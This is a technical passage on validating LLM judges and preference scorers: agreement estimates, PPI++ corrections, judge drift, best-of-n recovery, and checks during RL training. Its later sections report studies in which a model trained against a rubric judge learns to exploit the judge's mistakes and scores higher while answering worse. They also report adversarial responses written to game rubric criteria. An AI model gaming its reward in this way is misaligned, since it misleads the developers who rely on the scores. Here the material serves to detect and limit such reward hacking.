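The original method sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ from the data. If the scorer is unreliable, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of about 15 points was still too large.

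Chen and colleagues tested these methods on three pairs of models from Arena, with human labels for a random 10% of the votes. For some combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals based on raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen formula. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added almost no precision.

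Arawjo gives a formula for how much a scorer adds. If people label m of N pairs, and r is the correlation between the scorer's choices and theirs, the result is about as precise as one from

m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N))

human labels. When both sets of choices are evenly divided between the two models, r equals 2a − 1. With 200 labels and 1,000 pairs, a builder who believed the 82.5% figure would expect the precision of 302 labels. At 68% agreement, the library provides the precision of only 223. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all if r² is below 0.2, and the library's is 0.13.

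The labels used for correction must also be separate from the refinement set. The library agrees with people unusually often on the refinement pairs, so its bias looks smaller there than it is, and a correction based on those pairs would be too weak. Arawjo warns that even informally reading disagreements and adjusting a prompt causes this problem.

Running the scorer on more pairs doesn't remove its bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) looked at 23 pairs of AI systems where people clearly preferred one. At the sample sizes tested, human votes reliably identified the preferred system in all 23 pairs, but Claude Opus failed to do so in eight.

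### What a report should contain

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of LLM judges, proposes a reporting standard that includes the treatment of ties, the reliability of the human labels and, for any judge that someone has tuned, a fresh estimate on data kept out of the tuning. For the library, a short report could contain:

- **Refinement set:** 200 pairs, 82.5% agreement after revision.
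- **Validation set:** none. If there had been one, its size and the chosen version's agreement would go here.
- **Test set:** 200 pairs, 68% agreement, with a 95% interval of 61.5% to 74.5%. The report should also give the number of prompts and annotators, and use a clustered interval if pairs share them.
- **Change from the first version:** a gain of 3 points on the test set, from 18 improvements and 12 losses (p ≈ 0.36).
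- **Versions tried:** every version scored on each set, including rejected ones.
- **Human ceiling:** 78% for matching one person's label. A real builder would usually have to give an estimated range and explain where it came from.
- **Tie rule:** every pair has a winner and the library always picks one. Without the near-ties, agreement is 75.7% on 140 pairs.

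## Testing the scorer on new responses and under selection pressure

The library's 68% is an estimate for pairs like those in the test set, with the same kinds of prompt and responses from the same models. Suppose a developer uses the library to compare two newer models of similar quality, so that near-ties make up 60% of the pairs instead of 30%. Even if the library still matches 75.7% of the labels on clear pairs and 50% on near-ties, its agreement falls to 0.4 × 75.7 + 0.6 × 50 = 60.3%, below the test set's 95% interval.

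Agreement can fall further if the rules suit the new responses less well. It can also fall when people pick the highest-scoring response or train a model to produce such responses, because both favour whatever the scorer overrates.

### Judging newer models

Some rules stop being useful when new models replace the ones whose responses the builder read. A penalty for leftover placeholders has no effect once models stop leaving them, and the library may have no rule for the new models' mistakes.

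Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this effect in fine-tuned judges, which are existing language models trained further on judging tasks. They combined three models with three training methods to make nine kinds of judge. Each judge compared a correct and a wrong answer to an olympiad-style maths problem, both from the same model. They trained one version of each judge on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and another on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

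| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge retrained on newer models instead of the old judge | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: retrained judge instead of the old judge | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions instead of questions used in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

All nine old judges did worse on the newer answers. The mismatch between training and test answers is a better explanation than stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot, because eight of the nine retrained judges were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones.

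Of the 18 judges in the last row of the table, 17 did worse on new questions. The answers were new in both cases, so this loss comes from the questions alone. This is another reason to keep all pairs with the same prompt in one set.

These judges are neural networks and their labels mark correct answers, so the size of the losses may not carry over to a hand-built scorer of preferences. The builder can still run the same check before relying on the library's results for a new model. People label about 100 pairs containing the new model's responses, and the builder runs both the refined library and its first version on them.

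### Judge drift

A scorer in continuous use also faces changes in what users ask. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it evaluates change. They treat refinement as regular maintenance, with a system that collects human feedback on the judge's scores and periodically revises the prompt.

The test used conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. People had rated these conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias. Each run was a stream of 500 chatbot turns, with revisions after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly.

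Six revision methods with each of two judge models made twelve combinations. Their advantage over the original prompt shrank after the change, but all twelve were ahead of it again by the end. Most did not get back to their earlier lead. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 wrote new scoring rubrics for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano:

| Turns | Average error of the revised prompt | Compared with the original prompt |
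|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| 215–265, after the change | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| 266–417, after one more revision | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.44 | 36% lower |

For about 200 turns, the company would have been better off with its original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with specialization to the earlier feedback, but that their experiments do not establish that overfitting caused it.

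The system's reuse of records may have contributed. At each revision, the records collected since the previous revision serve as the refinement set, and the previous revision's refinement set becomes the validation set (the "development set" in *PromptOps*). The first revision has no earlier records, so it uses the same 20 for both. From then on, the system compares the current prompt with new candidates on records that earlier revisions may already have fitted, which favors the current prompt and light edits of it.

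The scheme also validates revisions on old turns. The revision after turn 265 chose between candidates using turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. Only the revision after turn 417 was validated on any turns from after the change, and the recovery in the table came after that revision. In this case, the system also picked the best of 13 rubrics on only 16 validation records, so luck had plenty of influence on the choice.

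The errors in the table avoid this problem because they are held-out results. The judge scored each turn before any revision could use its label, so the gains over the original prompt are real for these streams. The results may still somewhat overstate how well the methods work, since Kleinkop and colleagues chose the six methods for each judge from 23 candidates using streams from the same benchmark. They also assumed that accurate feedback arrives immediately, which is rare in practice.

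In a smaller experiment, revising the prompt whenever recent errors passed a threshold worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. With the most responsive setting, the average error over the whole stream was 0.47 instead of 0.53 for one method and 0.49 instead of 0.59 for another.

Once a scorer is in use, its builder needs a steady supply of new labels on randomly chosen recent pairs. With fifty labels a month, the standard error is 6.6 points at 68% agreement, so confirming a 10-point fall may take several months.

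An LLM judge can also change without the builder's knowledge if its provider updates the model. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labeled items that nobody uses for calibration. Since the items and labels never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. A library of local programs doesn't need this check. The anchor set can't reveal a change in what users ask, so it doesn't replace the new labels.

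### Picking the best of several responses

Developers often use best-of-n selection, which means generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method on 5,000 prompts from the Arena website. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores taken as given from an earlier project.

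Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But GPT-5 chose the best of the four only 31.6% of the time, when random choice would give about 25%. Landesberg measures the value of the choices as

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

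using averages over all prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation in scores is between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge that only distinguishes between these prompts will agree with the reference scores even if it can't pick the better response to a given prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

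Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of the pairs tied. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, having it compare two responses directly instead of scoring them separately cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures are for choosing between two responses and include 500 easy pairs, so they are not comparable with the 21.0% for choosing among four. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that had tied under separate scoring but had different reference scores. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% on the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% on the largest.

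Direct comparison was not always better than scoring each response separately. In a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse.

### From pair agreement to recovery

Preference pairs avoid the first of these problems because both responses answer the same prompt. We can roughly translate the library's agreement into recovery. Suppose that, within a prompt, scores and true quality follow normal distributions with correlation r. The highest of n scores is on average κ(n) standard deviations above the mean, where κ is the function used earlier for the luckiest of several versions. The response with that score is on average r × κ(n) standard deviations better than the mean, and the best response is on average κ(n) standard deviations better, so recovery is r.

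Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 of the prompts are close to this:

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Under the same assumptions, the scorer puts a pair in the right order with probability

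1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement of 68% corresponds to a correlation of r ≈ 0.54, and 82.5% to r ≈ 0.85. A builder who trusted the 82.5% from the refinement set would expect best-of-n selection to deliver 85% of the possible gain, when 54% is more realistic. The conversion from agreement to correlation is rough because it treats the labels as exact. Mistakes on near-ties matter little for selection, since the two responses are about equally good.

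It also assumes that the candidates vary as much in quality as the test pairs did, but several responses from one model are usually more alike. If the spread in quality halves and the scorer's errors stay the same size, r falls from 0.54 to 0.30 and agreement on pairs falls from 68% to 60%. The possible gain also halves, so the benefit of selection drops by almost three quarters.

Landesberg's results depend heavily on the choice of candidates. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four responses apart. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all the candidates came from one model, recovery was 2.2%.

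The right test for this use therefore draws candidates from the model and settings the developer will use, and reports recovery and the tie rate. If people can't rate every candidate, they can compare the scorer's pick with a random candidate for the same prompt. A scorer that picked at random would win about half of these comparisons, so a win rate near 50% means selection adds nothing.

The number of candidates in the test should also match the number used in practice. Suppose 1% of responses have a quirk that makes the library wrongly score them above any normal response. One of these responses wins about 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 15% with 16, and 47% with 64.

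### How training finds the scorer's mistakes

Training applies more pressure than selection because it changes which responses the model produces. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and the scorer scores them. The training algorithm makes responses that score above average more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of repetitions, anything that reliably earns a high score becomes common, whether or not people like it.

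Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best the model can then do is give each response a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the responses with the quirk are no better than others, but the library scores them 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. Their odds increase by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, which raises their share from 1% to 60%. In the 200 test pairs, only about four would contain such a response, so the quirk could lower held-out agreement by at most about 2 points.

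Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this kind of over-optimization with rubrics. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer met the criteria in a rubric. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the model on a separate medical benchmark.

Both scores rose at first, so the model was improving. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Claude is also an imperfect measure of quality, but a constant bias in its judgments would not make its score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

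Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. Performance on science questions still fell substantially, by 16 to 18 points.

A more accurate judge helps considerably. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92% of both. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

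| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. Some of the jump to 39% could come from random changes in its verdicts, which would also show up as new credits. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence that training was finding GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

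An accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

The formula for combining criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a model trained with a weighted sum learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its answers covered more but were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria not used in training. In medicine and dialogue, changing only the formula changed this result.

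### Agreement and resistance to exploitation

Training exploits a scorer's weaknesses, so the builder wants to find them first. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audited rubrics produced by several methods for such weaknesses. They measured how often a judge using each rubric agreed with human preferences on held-out pairs, and how consistently three judges applied it. They also had a language model write responses that tried to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The exploit rate is the share of these attempts that received a high score and that a separate model confirmed as violations.

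| Rubrics | Held-out agreement | Alpha between judges | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' method | 68.7% | 0.32 | 30% |
| AgentEval, based on task descriptions | 68.2% | 0.58 | 33% |
| AutoRule, based on explanations of preferences | 68.2% | 0.51 | 50% |
| Findeis and colleagues' method | 67.5% | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, criteria chosen by preference | 68.6% | 0.50 | 43% |
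| PReMISE, criteria revised against exploits | 64.9% | 0.52 | 36% |

The first four methods agree with people almost equally often, but their exploit rates range from 30% to 52%. High agreement between judges doesn't guarantee a low exploit rate either, because several judges can accept the same misleading response.

The last two rows show that different revisions fix different weaknesses. Keeping only criteria that usually favoured the preferred response raised held-out agreement by 3.6 points and barely changed the exploit rate. Rewriting criteria after seeing successful exploits cut the exploit rate by 10 points and left agreement unchanged. A builder who judged the second revision by agreement alone would have discarded it. Huang and colleagues ran a narrower test of the same kind when they audited formatting and other biases.

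These exploit rates depend on the model that wrote the misleading responses, and a stronger model might find more exploits. The model that confirmed the violations also made mistakes. When it flagged a response, at least two of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time. Roy and colleagues did not use the rubrics to train a model, so their results don't show whether a lower exploit rate leads to better training.

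### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

Work on reward models gives more direct evidence about how accuracy relates to results in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from existing benchmarks. The new prompts explain only part of the drop, because the new tasks are also harder and have four options instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. But scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those trained by Malik and colleagues, who suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original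 benchmark.

Benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from choosing the best of 16 responses. The models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two similar models.

Training results were quite different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tests beforehand:

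| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the Tulu family | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, with different training data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another family | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very weak reward model harmed the model being trained, but above an accuracy score of about 50, higher scores brought no further benefit. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, produced almost no improvement because it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

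Other studies mostly confirm that a scorer's accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training. *ToolRM* (2025) tested reward models for software tool use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared a general multilingual benchmark with one designed for cultural knowledge, the skill that training was meant to improve. *R-Align* (2026) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also looked at training.

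| Study | Use of the scores | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *ToolRM* | Best of 32 | 0.84 on average |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, general benchmark | Training | not significant (r² below 0.1) |
| The same study, matched benchmark | Training | above 0.77 (r² above 0.6) |
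| *R-Align* | Training | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | Training | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The matched benchmark is the exception, which suggests that accuracy can predict training results when the test closely resembles the intended use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

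Shang and colleagues explain why accuracy can be misleading. If the scorer wrongly orders two responses that both score below the model's current average, the mistake does little harm, since training makes both less likely. Errors on responses that the model almost never writes also matter little, unless training runs long enough to make them common. Some errors even help, because a low score for a mediocre response can stop the model from settling on it before it finds a better one.

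One version of accuracy ignores mistakes where all the worse responses score below the model's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those results was still below 0.4. Most of the tests used another reward model as the measure of true quality, so the results may differ when people are the judges.

### Checks during training

No test on a fixed set of pairs can replace checking the model as it trains. A builder who wants to use the library as a reward can start with a short run:

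1. Save a copy of the model at regular intervals.
2. Have each copy answer prompts that training does not use, and pair its responses with the original model's.
3. Ask people which response they prefer, without showing them the library's scores, and record the library's choices on the same pairs.
4. Stop training if the copies win more often according to the library but less often according to people.

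With 200 pairs per copy, each human win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a small decline could be due to chance. If labels are scarce, a stronger judge from a different family can check whether the gap between copies is widening, and people can label the pairs where the judge disagrees with the library.

The pairs where the library overrates the trained model are useful for revising the library, because they show mistakes that the original test set was unlikely to contain. The builder then needs to do another training run with the revised library and collect new labels, since training may expose different mistakes. The builder also needs fresh labels for the copy with the highest human win rate before reporting that rate.
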